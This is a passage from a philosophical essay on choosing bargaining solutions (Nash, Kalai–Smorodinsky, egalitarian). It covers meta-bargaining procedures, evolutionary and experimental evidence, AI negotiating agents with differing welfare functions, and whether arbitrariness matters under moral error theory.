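It is an equilibrium for both men to name the Nash solution, because the other man's claim never changes and so neither can gain by switching. No other equilibrium outcome is possible if every other solution they may name gives way to the Nash solution, as Jack's did. Any man getting less than his Nash share could then get that share by switching to the Nash solution.

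But with some solutions, a player's claim stays the same in every round. The egalitarian solution also satisfies independence, so if Jack names it, he always claims 6.75. If Bill names the Nash solution, their claims never become compatible and both men get nothing. Bill does better by naming the egalitarian solution too, so both men naming it is another equilibrium.

To make the Nash solution the only winner, somebody has to limit which solutions the parties may name. Requiring Pareto-optimality, symmetry and scale invariance excludes the egalitarian solution and, by Nash's theorem, every other solution except Nash's that satisfies independence. Even this may not be enough, since *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms* (Bruner 2018) points out that a solution can violate independence without moving all the way to its rival's choice.

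Jack, who wants to name the egalitarian solution, can ask why it isn't on the list. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, answers this complaint with a procedure that lets the parties name any solution. This procedure still leads to the Nash solution and works for any number of parties. But Jack can then ask why they should use it.

### Other procedures, other winners

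Van Damme's procedure can leave gains unclaimed. Suppose Bill names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Jack names the Nash solution, so each names the rule that gives the other man more. Bill claims 11.17 and Jack claims 5. These claims are compatible, but Bill could have had 12 at no cost to Jack. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg 1999) shows that the procedure fails Pareto-optimality and corrects it in a way that still supports the Nash solution.

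Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's procedure so that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution became the only one worth naming. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), Chun's version also fails Pareto-optimality, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is still the only one worth naming in a corrected version. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes another change to Chun's procedure that makes the egalitarian solution the only one that is an equilibrium in every problem.

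Under the procedure in Naeve-Steinweg's *The Averaging Mechanism* (1997), each party does best to name the rule that gives him everything, whatever the other names. When both do this, the outcome is the one given by another of Howard Raiffa's rules. For Bill and Jack, that rule starts at (9, 4.25), halfway between (18, 0) and (0, 8.5). That point becomes the new baseline, and the next point, (11.25, 5.13), is halfway between the best outcomes each can get from there. One more step reaches the frontier at (11.44, 5.19).

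| Procedure | Solution it supports | Outcome for Bill and Jack |
|---|---|---|
| van Damme's, or Trockel's | Nash | (12, 5) |
| Averaging | Raiffa's step-by-step rule | (11.44, 5.19) |
| Chun's | Kalai–Smorodinsky | (11.17, 5.28) |
| The further change to Chun's | Egalitarian | (6.75, 6.75) |

The procedure affects the outcome even when the parties name solutions sincerely. The procedure in Anbarci and Yi's (1992) *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* raises the baseline in each round instead of crossing out deals. Suppose Bill names the Nash solution, Jack names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and the new baseline gives each man the smaller of the two amounts these solutions assign him, which makes it (11.17, 5). The part of the frontier still open is a straight line, on which the two solutions agree, so the men settle halfway along it at (11.59, 5.14). Under van Damme's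 procedure, the same two proposals gave Bill 12.

### Does the regress stop?

Bill would vote for van Damme's procedure and Jack for the one that supports the egalitarian solution. They could bargain over the procedure, but then they would need another procedure for that bargaining.

If the parties may name any rule, choosing a rule is the same bargaining problem as choosing a deal, so moving up a level doesn't make the disagreement easier to settle. For every deal on the frontier there is a rule that picks it, and if the parties can't agree on a rule, they keep what they started with. The feasible set and the disagreement point are therefore unchanged, and a party who had no reason to accept a particular solution when choosing a deal has none when choosing a rule.

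A procedure avoids this only by adding something that a party could reject. Van Damme's adds the step of crossing out deals. Bruner, who uses a similar step, justifies it by assuming that each party's solution reflects what that party thinks is fair. So if both solutions give Bill at most 12, both parties think it would be unfair for him to get more. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, also treat rival solutions as different notions of fairness. An error theorist can't use this justification, because they don't think that any deal is unfair.

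Self-interest could justify crossing out these deals, since nobody is asking for them. But doing so weakens solutions that depend on unchosen deals, such as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and leaves other solutions unaffected. Supporters of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore have no reason to accept this procedure as the way to choose between solutions.

In practice the regress can stop because the parties get tired. Bill and Jack are arguing about 0.83 of Bill's units and 0.28 of Jack's, and another evening of argument might be worse for each of them than losing that amount. Each would then have a selfish reason to accept whichever procedure was already available. But he would have had the same reason to accept any other procedure, had that one been available instead.

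### Following a custom

Most people who divide things never discuss the rule, because they already know what others will ask for. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled how such expectations could arise. In a simple version, people meet in random pairs to divide 10 units, and each demands 4, 5 or 6. If the demands add up to more than 10, both people get nothing. Demands that do well become more common, because the people who make them have more children or imitators.

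If everyone demands 5, a newcomer who demands 6 gets nothing, and one who demands 4 gets only 4, so the equal split is stable. But a population in which two thirds of people demand 4 and one third demand 6 is also stable. Both groups average 4, while newcomers who demand 5 average only 3.33, because they get nothing in a third of their meetings. Skyrms found that populations are more likely to arrive at the equal split.

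A custom of this kind passes the test that the axioms failed. If everyone Bill meets will demand 5, he has a reason of his own to demand 5, whatever he thinks of equality. But he can't learn from the custom how to trade with Jack, because the rival rules give different results only when the parties' positions differ.

Bruner therefore models populations whose members follow general rules, so that they know what to do in new situations. He measures success in amounts of some resource instead of utility, and assumes that each person is equally likely to be on either side of a deal. If two people's rules pick different outcomes, they get no deal. He finds that every rule is then at least neutrally stable, meaning that a few newcomers with another rule can't do better than the people already there. The newcomers get no deal when their rule picks a different outcome from the established rule,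 and do only as well as everyone else when it picks the same one.

Suppose the numbers in Bill and Jack's problem are dollars, and everyone is in Bill's position half the time. People who follow the egalitarian solution average $6.75 with each other, and people who follow the Nash solution average $8.50. Even so, the Nash solution will spread among egalitarians only if more than 44 per cent of the population already follow it, because below that level its followers lose too many deals. So which rule survives depends mainly on how common each rule was at the start.

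### Why utilitarians do well in Bruner's model

Bruner then lets people with different rules try to resolve their disagreement. They cross out every deal that gives someone more than either rule would, and apply their rules again. As in van Damme's procedure, rules that satisfy independence always select the same deal as before, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution shifts toward the other rule's deal.

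| Rule | Average when two followers meet | What happens when a follower meets a Kalai–Smorodinsky follower |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | $6.75 | They settle at the egalitarian outcome |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $8.22 | They agree at once |
| Nash | $8.50 | They settle at the Nash outcome |
| Utilitarian, taking (14, 4) | $9.00 | They settle at the utilitarian outcome |

A few Kalai–Smorodinsky followers can now spread among egalitarians. They average $6.75 with egalitarians, the same as egalitarians average with each other, but $8.22 among themselves. Once they are common, utilitarians can spread, because utilitarians average $9 with Kalai–Smorodinsky followers, who average $8.22 with each other. Utilitarians could not have spread among egalitarians directly, because neither group ever gives way.

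Nobody can displace the utilitarians, since no rule has a higher average. Bruner proves that the utilitarian solution is the only one of the four that is at least neutrally stable whatever mix of problems people face. He also uses this idea against Gauthier, who worried that egoists would undermine a community that followed his principle. Members of such a community apply the principle only with people who share it, and otherwise do the best they can for themselves. When they meet someone who always demands the utilitarian share, their best response is to accept that demand. People who are not egoists but have a different idea of fairness can therefore take over the community.

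Bruner calls the model exploratory and a proof of possibility, and its assumptions favour the utilitarian solution. If people are equally likely to be on either side and success means a high average, a rule that maximises the total is bound to do well. Bruner grants that the assumption about sides isn't always reasonable. A tenant who will never be a landlord has no reason to care about the average of what tenants and landlords get. The model also assumes that everyone's gains are amounts of the same resource, which supplies the common unit that Bill and Jack lack.

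### How mistakes select a custom

When several customs are stable, occasional mistakes can move a population from one to another. Over a long period, the population will spend most of its time at the custom that is hardest to upset. The economist Peyton Young used this idea in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993). People from two groups, such as landlords and tenants, meet in pairs and make demands. Each person hears about some past deals, uses them to predict what the other will demand, and, except for rare mistakes, makes the best reply.

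Suppose people in Bill's position usually get 13 and people in Jack's position get 4.5. If some of Jack's group mistakenly demand 4.6, Bill's group must choose between demanding 13, which will sometimes fail, and demanding a safe 12.8. By demanding 12.8 they give up 1.5 per cent of their gain, so they will switch if they expect such mistakes in more than 1.5 per cent of their meetings. For the custom to move the other way, some of Bill's group would have to mistakenly demand 13.2 often enough that Jack's group accepted 4.4. Jack's group would lose 2.2 per cent of their gain by accepting 4.4, so it takes more mistakes to make them switch. The custom therefore tends to move in Jack's favour.

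Moving the custom away from (12, 5) in either direction takes more mistakes than bringing it back, so the population stays there most of the time. The same balance of percentages defines the Nash solution. If one group hears about more past deals than the other, misleading that group takes more mistakes, so it does better. If Bill's group hears about twice as many, the custom settles at (14, 4), the outcome of a weighted Nash solution. The weights are facts about what each group knows, and we can measure them without looking at the division.

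In *Conventional Contracts* (1998), Young changed the game, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution won instead. The two people must now name exactly the same deal or they get nothing, and all mistakes are equally likely. The most disruptive mistake is now the one that offers someone their best possible deal. At (12, 5), people in Jack's position will switch to naming their own best deal, worth 8.5, if they expect more than 37 per cent of the other group to name it. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, it takes more than 38 per cent to make either group switch, and no other custom can withstand as many mistakes.

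*Conventional Contracts, Intentional Behavior and Logit Choice* (Sung-Ha Hwang and co-authors, 2018) instead assumes that people are less likely to make a mistake the more they would lose by it, and that when they depart from the custom they do so in their own favour. Someone who gets 4 under the custom has less to lose by demanding more than someone who gets 14, so the worse-off group demands more more often. This moves the custom towards equal gains, and the model selects the egalitarian solution. If people's mistakes aren't biased in their own favour, the model selects yet another rule.

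The egalitarian result needs a common unit, because it rests on the assumption that losing one unit deters both groups equally. We could set this unit without any moral premise by observing how quickly each group's mistakes become rarer as the losses from them grow. But the unit would then measure how cautious people are when they bargain, and it would not show that their gains matter equally.

Peter Vanderschraaf's *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (2018) uses a simpler kind of learning. People predict others' demands from what they have seen before, then make their best reply. They can learn many different customs, but in Vanderschraaf's model they tend towards equal gains. Changing the units of a person's utility doesn't change their best reply. So if these learners tend towards gains that are equal in particular units, something else must have introduced those units, such as the list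 of demands they may make or the beliefs they start with.

### The cheapest norm to enforce

In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which division a society could maintain at the lowest cost. Two people can make a good worth $1, but either could steal it unfinished and sell it for 60 cents. Without a norm against stealing, each would try to steal it before the other did, and they would never finish it. A norm says how to divide the dollar and penalises anyone who takes more. If the division is 70–30, the person who gets 30 cents will steal unless the penalty is worth at least 30 cents. If it is 50–50, a penalty of 10 cents is enough for both, so the equal split costs the least to enforce.

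Other kinds of enforcement favour other divisions. Suppose that anyone who tries to take more than the norm allows may get caught and end up with nothing. If the chance of getting caught is the same however much they try to take, they might as well try to take everything. The person most tempted is then the one whose share gives them the smallest fraction of the utility they would get from the whole dollar, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution minimises that temptation. If the chance starts at zero and rises with the amount they try to take, small thefts are the main danger. Each person's temptation then depends on the percentage by which an extra cent would raise their utility, and the Nash solution makes these percentages equal.

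The table shows the result when one person is risk-neutral and the other is as risk-averse as the country that bargained with the European Union over a tariff.

| Enforcement | Cheapest norm | Risk-averse person's share |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed penalty in money | Equal money split | 50 cents |
| A fixed chance of getting caught | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38 cents |
| A chance that rises with the amount taken | Nash | 33 cents |

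Tatur also considers what follows if we don't know how a society enforces its norms. In this example, any share from about 29 to 50 cents for the risk-averse person could be the easiest norm to maintain under some method of enforcement. Shares outside that range are never better, because some other division is at least as easy to maintain under every method the model allows. This rules out extreme divisions but doesn't settle which share within the 21-cent range to choose.

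These results assume that both people face the same enforcement and have the same chance to steal. If one would have to spend 5 cents to steal the good, the cheapest norm gives that person 47.5 cents and the other 52.5. The person who can steal more easily gets more, which resembles the threat advantage Rawls complained about.

Low enforcement costs give whoever pays them a reason to prefer a norm, but the risk-averse person may not have that reason. If she gets 33 cents under the norm that is cheapest to enforce and pays little of the enforcement cost, she may prefer a norm that costs more to enforce but gives her 50 cents.

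### Binmore's naturalism

Most people who build evolutionary models of bargaining want to explain norms. Binmore, whom Bruner names as a possible exception, also wants to say something about which norms to adopt. In *Natural Justice* (2005), he argues that people apply an inherited sense of fairness by imagining that they don't know which side of the deal they will be on. They also need a scale for comparing one person's gains with another's, which he thinks comes from their culture's history. The result is equal gains on that scale if nobody can force them to keep the agreement, and the largest total gain if somebody can.

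For Binmore, this is all the justification a fairness norm can have, and no further standard could make the norm correct or incorrect. An error theorist can accept nearly all of this, as long as "fair" means only "what people with this inherited sense would call fair".

A common objection is that the history of a norm explains why people follow it but doesn't give them a reason to. Suppose landlords by custom get twice the weight of tenants because landlords hear about more deals. A tenant can accept this explanation and still ask why tenants should put up with the custom. Binmore can answer that if the tenant is asking whether the custom is really fair, the question has no answer, and the error theorist has to agree.

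But the tenant may be asking about her own interests, and then the answer depends on what she can change. As long as every landlord expects the customary share, a tenant who demands more gets nothing, so she has a good reason to accept the custom, though the tenants as a group may not. In Young's model, a fairly small number of people who demand a little more can move the custom if landlords hear about those demands. Tenants could organise to do this, and once the custom had moved, each landlord would have the same kind of reason to accept the new division as the tenant had to accept the old one.

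## Defending the choice by what people accept

The tenant's reason for accepting the customary share lasts only until she can change the custom. She would have a more durable reason if she approved of the division herself. So perhaps we could base the axioms on attitudes people already share, without claiming that those attitudes are correct. Even an error theorist could treat such attitudes as facts about what the parties want.

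This would help Bill and Jack only if the attitudes favoured one set of axioms over its rivals, and the man who lost by the choice shared those attitudes. Researchers have looked for such attitudes by watching people bargain over money and by asking people which divisions are just.

### Dollars, lottery tickets and chips

In *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974), Nydegger and Owen tested Nash's axioms on 30 pairs of male undergraduates seated face to face. Ten pairs could have a dollar if they agreed on how to divide it. All ten split it equally, as symmetry and Pareto-optimality require. Another ten pairs had the same task, except that one person could receive at most 60 cents. Independence requires that this cap make no difference, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the capped person only 37.5 cents. All ten pairs again split the dollar equally.

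The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one person and 1 cent each to the other. If utility rises in proportion to money, this is the original problem in different units, so scale invariance requires 30 chips each, or 60 cents for one person and 30 for the other. Every pair instead gave 20 chips to the first person and 40 to the second, so that both got 40 cents.

A defender of scale invariance can object that money isn't utility. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, met this objection by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Each person could win only their own prize, and someone with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning it. If people care only about their own prize, their chance of winning it is a correct von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, whatever their attitude to risk. As with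 the silver dollar and the Rolls-Royce, the size of the prizes then affects only the units, so the Nash solution gives each person half the tickets.

*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports one game in which the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. The eight pairs who knew only their own prizes divided the tickets almost equally. In the eleven pairs who knew both prizes, the person with the smaller prize got, on average, 35 percentage points more of the tickets than the other. A gap of 50 points would have made their expected winnings equal.

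The 1982 paper adds an experiment that undermines reading this result as evidence that scale invariance holds when people can't compare their prizes. In 184 games, people bargained anonymously by computer over chips they could exchange for cash. In half the games, giving the second person one more chip took two from the first. Scale invariance then requires the first person to end up with 37.5 more chips than the second. But even when neither knew what the other's chips were worth, the average gap was only between 2 and 7 chips. People moved towards equal money when they knew what each other's chips were worth, and otherwise towards equal chips.

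Participants usually did not choose equality when it would benefit nobody. In another game, one person could have up to a 60 per cent chance of the larger prize and the other up to 30 per cent, and both could have their maximum at once. Seventeen of 19 pairs agreed on 60 and 30, and only one pair agreed on 30 each.

### Bargaining over hens

In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) tested more axioms and placed fewer restrictions on how people bargained. Their 210 participants, nearly all students in Paris and Tokyo, had five minutes per round to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned real money. They could chat and make any offer. Between rounds, the researchers changed how many eggs each person's hens laid, how many hens each would have without a deal, and whether one of them had to pay tax on earnings above a limit.

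| Axiom | Nydegger and Owen | Navarro and Veszteg |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimality | All 30 pairs divided everything | 99 per cent of deals divided all the hens, but 14 per cent of pairs made no deal |
| Symmetry | All 10 pairs split equally | 94 of 105 pairs split equally |
| Independence | The cap changed nothing | A tax that left the usual deals untouched changed little |
| Monotonicity | The capped person gained nothing from the cap | A tax that ruled out the usual deals cost the taxed person about 11 units of money |
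| Scale invariance | All 10 pairs violated it | People whose hens laid twice as many eggs usually got half as many hens |

Carla and Dan's case showed that no rule can satisfy all five of these axioms. The participants acted as if they had given up scale invariance, as the egalitarian solution does. Navarro and Veszteg conclude that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the two that economists use most, predict poorly.

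But these results support independence less than they seem to, because a habit of splitting money equally explains nearly everything in the table. Someone who always splits equally will satisfy independence and monotonicity without having a view about either, since removing unequal deals doesn't affect the choice of someone who would never have picked them.

In some rounds, people agreed to equal splits even when one of them would have earned more without a deal. In one round, one participant would have earned 180 units without a deal and the other 30, yet the most common agreement gave them 100 each. Only 48 per cent of the deals in that round gave both people at least as much as they would have earned without one. Equal splits became rare only when the stronger person would have had to give up 62 per cent or more of their fallback.

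A theorist can answer that someone who takes 100 when they could have had 180 must care about equality, so money doesn't measure their utility and the deal is better for them than no deal. This is reasonable, but it also weakens the evidence against scale invariance, because lottery tickets, like money, measure utility only for people who don't mind what the other person wins. The answer also doesn't help anyone choose a rule. If Bill and Jack care about equality, their utilities already reflect this, and they still have to decide how to divide the gains in utility.

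But one person's attitude to equality can give the other a selfish reason to compromise. In 64 per cent of the pairs that failed to agree, the person with the worse fallback refused to take less money than their partner. If Jack would do the same, Bill has a reason to offer him more, whatever Bill thinks about equality. Jack's attitude works as a threat, so it no longer gives Bill this reason once an arbitrator can impose a division.

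### Needs, tastes and beliefs

People who split money equally may do so only because they fear the other person will refuse anything else. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, avoided this problem by asking applicants to the Hebrew University how two other people, Jones and Smith, should divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. Both care only about the vitamin.

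Another group saw the same numbers presented as tastes. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. A different group read that Jones and Smith merely had different beliefs about how much of the vitamin each fruit contains. In the table, Smith gets whatever Jones doesn't, and neither gets any fruit if they fail to agree, unless the table states otherwise.

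| What Jones gets | Rules that pick it | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | Equal split of each fruit | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, if Smith starts with the avocados | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, if each starts with half of both fruits | 8% | 24% | 4% |
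| 12 grapefruit | Nash, utilitarian | 2% | 35% | 7% |

A rule based only on utilities has to treat needs and tastes alike. The respondents treated them differently. The Nash solution with a baseline of nothing was their most popular choice for tastes but got almost no support for needs. This supports Roemer's complaint that utilities leave out too much.

The kind of interest at stake also affected whether people respected scale invariance. Yaari and Bar-Hillel changed Smith's figure from 50 to 20, which only rescales his utility. When the figure described what his body could absorb, 82 per cent of a new group gave him 8 grapefruit instead of 4, so that both men still got the same amount of the vitamin. When it described what he would pay, only 6 per cent compensated him like this, while 75 per cent chose either the Kalai–Smorodinsky or the Nash division, neither of which had changed. Many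 people may therefore accept scale invariance in a barter like Bill and Jack's, where only tastes are at stake. But those 75 per cent split 28 to 47 between the two solutions, so accepting the axiom didn't lead them to a single rule.

A third of the people who saw the beliefs version did not even choose a Pareto-optimal division. They split each fruit equally, although Jones and Smith would both expect more of the vitamin if Smith had all the avocados and Jones had 8 or 9 grapefruit. As a possible reason, Yaari and Bar-Hillel suggest that Jones might refuse to trade his avocados for some of Smith's grapefruit because he thinks avocados are worthless and the trade would harm Smith.

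The goods themselves mattered too. In one more version, Jones needed some avocado in order to absorb the vitamin from grapefruit, and Smith needed only avocados. The men's possible utilities were exactly the same as in the original version about needs, but the share of people who chose equal utilities fell from 82 to 37 per cent. Slightly more, 38 per cent, preferred to give each man half of the avocados, the only fruit that both could use. (By mistake, the researchers left out one of the five options, but only 8 per cent had chosen it in the original version.)

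The respondents were young Israelis with five minutes to answer a hypothetical question at the end of an entrance exam. Yaari and Bar-Hillel got similar answers from economists, including some who had weeks to think. In a later laboratory experiment, *The impact of need on distributive decisions*, Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) assigned people different thresholds of need. Many participants took other people's thresholds into account, but they did so less as the thresholds rose, especially above an equal share. Yaari and Bar-Hillel had found a similar limit when they lowered Smith's figure to 9.1 milligrams. Equal vitamins would then have left Jones with 2 grapefruit, and only 38 per cent of 52 people chose that division.

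People don't give all needs the same importance, either. In *Winter is coming*, Bauer, Romann and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people in an online study how much someone needed firewood. The respondents gave different weight to surviving the winter, not feeling cold, joining in social life and heating an art studio. So people who agree that needs should count may still disagree about how to weigh Jack's need against Bill's.

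It isn't clear that people who approve of a division also approve of the principle behind it. In *Judgments Regarding the Fair Division of Goods*, Hurley, Cuff and colleagues (2011) described five principles of division to different people in words, numbers, or both. In an earlier report on this research, *Preferences over the Fair Division of Goods* (2009), Hurley, Buckley and colleagues write that the effects of these descriptions are consistent with people not understanding which numbers follow from which principle. Someone might therefore accept a stated axiom but reject the divisions it requires.

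### Moral judgement as imagined bargaining

Judgements that vary this much may still have a common source. According to a recent theory in psychology, resource-rational contractualism, moral judgement approximates what the people affected would agree to if they could bargain without limits on time or information. Real bargaining is slow, so people use quicker methods. They might imagine the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or follow a rule that has worked before. On this theory, people's judgements could vary because they use different shortcuts to approximate the same ideal agreement.

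Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems use the same methods, including simulated bargaining. They formalize the ideal agreement as the Nash solution, though they also mention the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. On their proposal, an AI system should pick the method that maximizes the expected product of everyone's gains, minus a penalty for the resources the method uses.

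With this formula, somebody has to choose the units of utility, which the Nash solution was meant to avoid. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten, the product becomes ten times as large, but the term for the resources the method uses stays the same. A method that used too many resources to be worthwhile may now be worth using, although nobody's preferences have changed. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as one possible statement of their idea, so this doesn't refute their theory. But the theory doesn't independently support Nash's axioms either, because it assumes the Nash solution instead of deriving it from people's judgements.

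In a June 2026 commentary on the theory, researchers reported asking people about the morality of two "rational" scenarios. Over 80 per cent judged the outcome of one immoral, and a plurality judged the other immoral. The commentators present this as a problem for Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, but they also write about Nash equilibria, which are different, and they call the outcome people condemned "Nash Pareto-optimal". In Nash's demand game, even a division that leaves Jack with almost nothing can be a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. The finding therefore shows that people can condemn an outcome that is rational in this broad sense. It counts against the Nash solution only if the condemned outcome also had the largest product of utility gains.

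### What acceptance can support

If everyone subject to an axiom accepted it, none of them would ask for a reason, and none could complain that a theorist had imposed it. That would be enough for many practical purposes, even for an error theorist. But their acceptance would not make the axiom correct, and it would not give a newcomer who rejected the axiom a reason to accept it.

Disagreement shows that people can contest an axiom, not that the axiom is mistaken. If 82 per cent of people favour a division, the other 18 per cent still have no reason of their own to accept it. A non-objectivist who thinks that fairness depends on what most of a community approves of could call that division fair, but would have little basis for calling any division fair in the tastes version, where none got more than 35 per cent.

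Symmetry is the least contested axiom, since nearly everyone splits equally when their positions are the same. But the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions already agree in those cases. When positions differ, the most common preference is for equal money, and Bill and Jack have no money. Like the players who knew only how many chips each had, they might try to equalise what they can see, which is the number of goods. With nine goods, the closest they can get is five and four. Jack has four goods at (14, 4) and five at (12, 5), so they would still have to decide who gets the ball.

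### Agents trained on different ideals

When the parties accept different rules, they may fail to reach a deal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) is an early description of this problem in machine learning. Two companies might separately train AI systems to negotiate for them, each with its own welfare function, a formula for what counts as a good joint outcome.

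Suppose two agents each choose B or S at the same time. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If their choices differ, they get nothing. An agent trained to maximize the utilitarian sum will choose B, and one trained to maximize the smaller payoff will choose S, so when they meet, both get nothing. An agent trained to maximize the Nash product would prefer to toss a coin between the two options. In a symmetric game, all three formulas would recommend the same fair coin toss, so the difficulty arises only in asymmetric games.

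Stastny and colleagues show that common methods for training agents to cooperate fail in games of this kind. One method trains an agent to maximise a given welfare function and to punish a partner that departs from the resulting plan. A partner that follows a different welfare function will also depart from the plan, so the agent punishes it as if it were cheating.

The researchers propose letting each agent accept several welfare functions and look for one that its partner also accepts. In their experiments this increased cooperation significantly but did not eliminate failures. An agent that accepts more welfare functions reaches agreement more often, but it is also easier to exploit, because its partner can insist on whichever one suits it best. In van Damme's procedure, too, a player using a rule that never changed its claim could make a player using a more flexible rule give way. A developer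 who expects other agents to be flexible therefore has a reason to make its own agent inflexible, and if every developer does this, the agents will again fail to agree.

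## Whether the remaining arbitrariness matters if nothing is objectively valuable

Someone choosing a bargaining rule may find that each candidate leaves somebody with no reason of their own to accept it. This is a defect only if the choice fails to meet some standard, and if nothing is objectively valuable, it isn't obvious which standard that is.

### Dropping the complaint

An error theorist might reject the complaint of arbitrariness outright:

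1. To complain that a choice of rule is arbitrary is to say that it ought to rest on a reason and doesn't.
2. If there are no moral facts, it isn't true that the choice morally ought to rest on anything.
3. So someone who denies moral facts can ignore the complaint.

This argument doesn't refute the factual part of the complaint. The egalitarian outcome changes when we rescale Bill's numbers, whether or not anyone minds. Whether an arbitrator chose a rule because he likes Jack is also a matter of fact, whatever we think of morality. Only the claim that such things are bad needs a standard, and that standard could come from rationality or from what the parties want.

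Sobel discusses a demand of the first kind, which the philosopher Julia Markovits makes of people's ends. Markovits finds something "arbitrary and dogmatic" in valuing many unrelated things that we merely happen to value, with no deeper explanation of why they matter. If she is right, arbitrariness is a fault in reasoning, and nobody can escape it by giving up morality. But her demand applies to Bill's liking for the pen as much as to a theorist's liking for scale invariance. Someone who accepts it should object to bargaining theory before any rule is chosen, because the theory takes people's likings as given. If Bill needs no further reason to want the pen, it is hard to insist that the theorist needs one for wanting the axiom.

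A more modest requirement of rationality is that people's choices serve their own aims. An arbitrator who wants the outcome to reflect only what Bill and Jack prefer would defeat that aim by using a rule that depends on the units of utility. Jack doesn't have that aim, so he isn't irrational to argue for the units that suit him. If the arbitrator is going to equalise gains, Jack does best to argue for measuring utility in books, which gives him 7.56.

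The demand for a reason may also be a preference. Suppose Jack would rather haggle and end up with 4.5 than let an arbitrator's taste decide and get 5. Then avoiding an imposed choice is worth more than half a unit to him. This preference is a fact about Jack, like his liking for the knife. It gives him a reason to turn the arbitrator down, but it doesn't give Bill one.

*Ethics Without Errors* takes up the "Now What?" problem of what people should do once they accept an error theory. It argues that some proposed solutions are hard to reconcile with the theory, and raises the objection that people can't manage in practice without ethical discourse. Two people haggling over a knife probably can, but an arbitrator who has to defend a decision to the loser may find it harder. If he accepts the error theory and calls (12, 5) "the fair division" to get Bill to accept it, he is using a word that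 he believes describes nothing.

So an error theorist can drop the moral complaint. But when Bill asked why he should take 12, he wanted to know what he would gain by accepting the rule, and that isn't a moral complaint. Even if the missing reason isn't a defect, it can cause practical problems. If Bill would gain nothing, he will refuse when he can, and somebody will have to force him when he can't.

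### Impartiality as a moral premise

A moral realist may reply that we can't drop moral standards so easily, because we rely on one whenever we insist on treating two people's wishes alike. The philosopher David Enoch thinks that there are moral facts which don't depend on us at all. In *How Objectivity Matters*, and later in his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), he uses conflicts between people to argue for moral objectivity. His first target is a deliberately crude view. Mancuso (2017), in *Enoch's "Taking-Morality-Seriously Thought" Unpacked and at Work in the Argument from Impartiality*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly like this:

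1. Suppose that moral judgements merely report preferences, like a preference for tennis over a film.
2. Then moral conflicts are just conflicts of preference.
3. In a conflict of preference, people ought to seek an impartial solution, and it is wrong to stand one's ground.
4. So in a moral conflict, too, it is wrong to stand one's ground.
5. But in some moral conflicts it is permissible, or even required, to stand one's ground.
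6. So moral judgements don't merely report preferences.

In a conversation with Marshall, *shameless realism goes robust*, Enoch illustrated the third step with two people who can afford only one scoop of ice cream. One prefers chocolate and the other vanilla, so they should compromise, perhaps on strawberry. The review of *Taking Morality Seriously* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the fifth step with two people who find a stray dog. One wants to care for it while looking for its owner and the other wants to torture it, and the first person shouldn't offer to compromise.

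Hardly anyone thinks that moral judgements are like a taste for tennis. More careful views treat moral attitudes as a special kind of preference, and Enoch's only objection to them is that their defenders struggle to explain what makes these preferences special. Mancuso points out that Enoch's argument then challenges these defenders to explain this but doesn't refute their views.

Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, doubt that conflicts of preference and moral conflicts differ in the way Enoch needs. Conflicting preferences don't always call for compromise. If you own two watches and somebody who has none wants both, you don't owe them one. If one person would like more stars in the sky and another likes the sky as it is, neither has to become indifferent. Friends who disagree about tennis should compromise, perhaps because each would rather spend the afternoon together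 than do what they like alone, and they risk losing that if they stand their ground. Moral conflicts can have the same structure. If two people can save a child only by acting together, and each thinks a different method is slightly better morally, they should toss a coin.

Manne and Sobel also offer a rival explanation, that people may sometimes stand their ground because something important is at stake. For example, a husband who shares his meals with his wife wants to start eating shrimp. She might refuse because she thinks eating shrimp is wrong, or only because it disgusts her. Manne and Sobel find her refusal equally acceptable in both cases, since a veto over what one eats matters more than eating whatever one likes.

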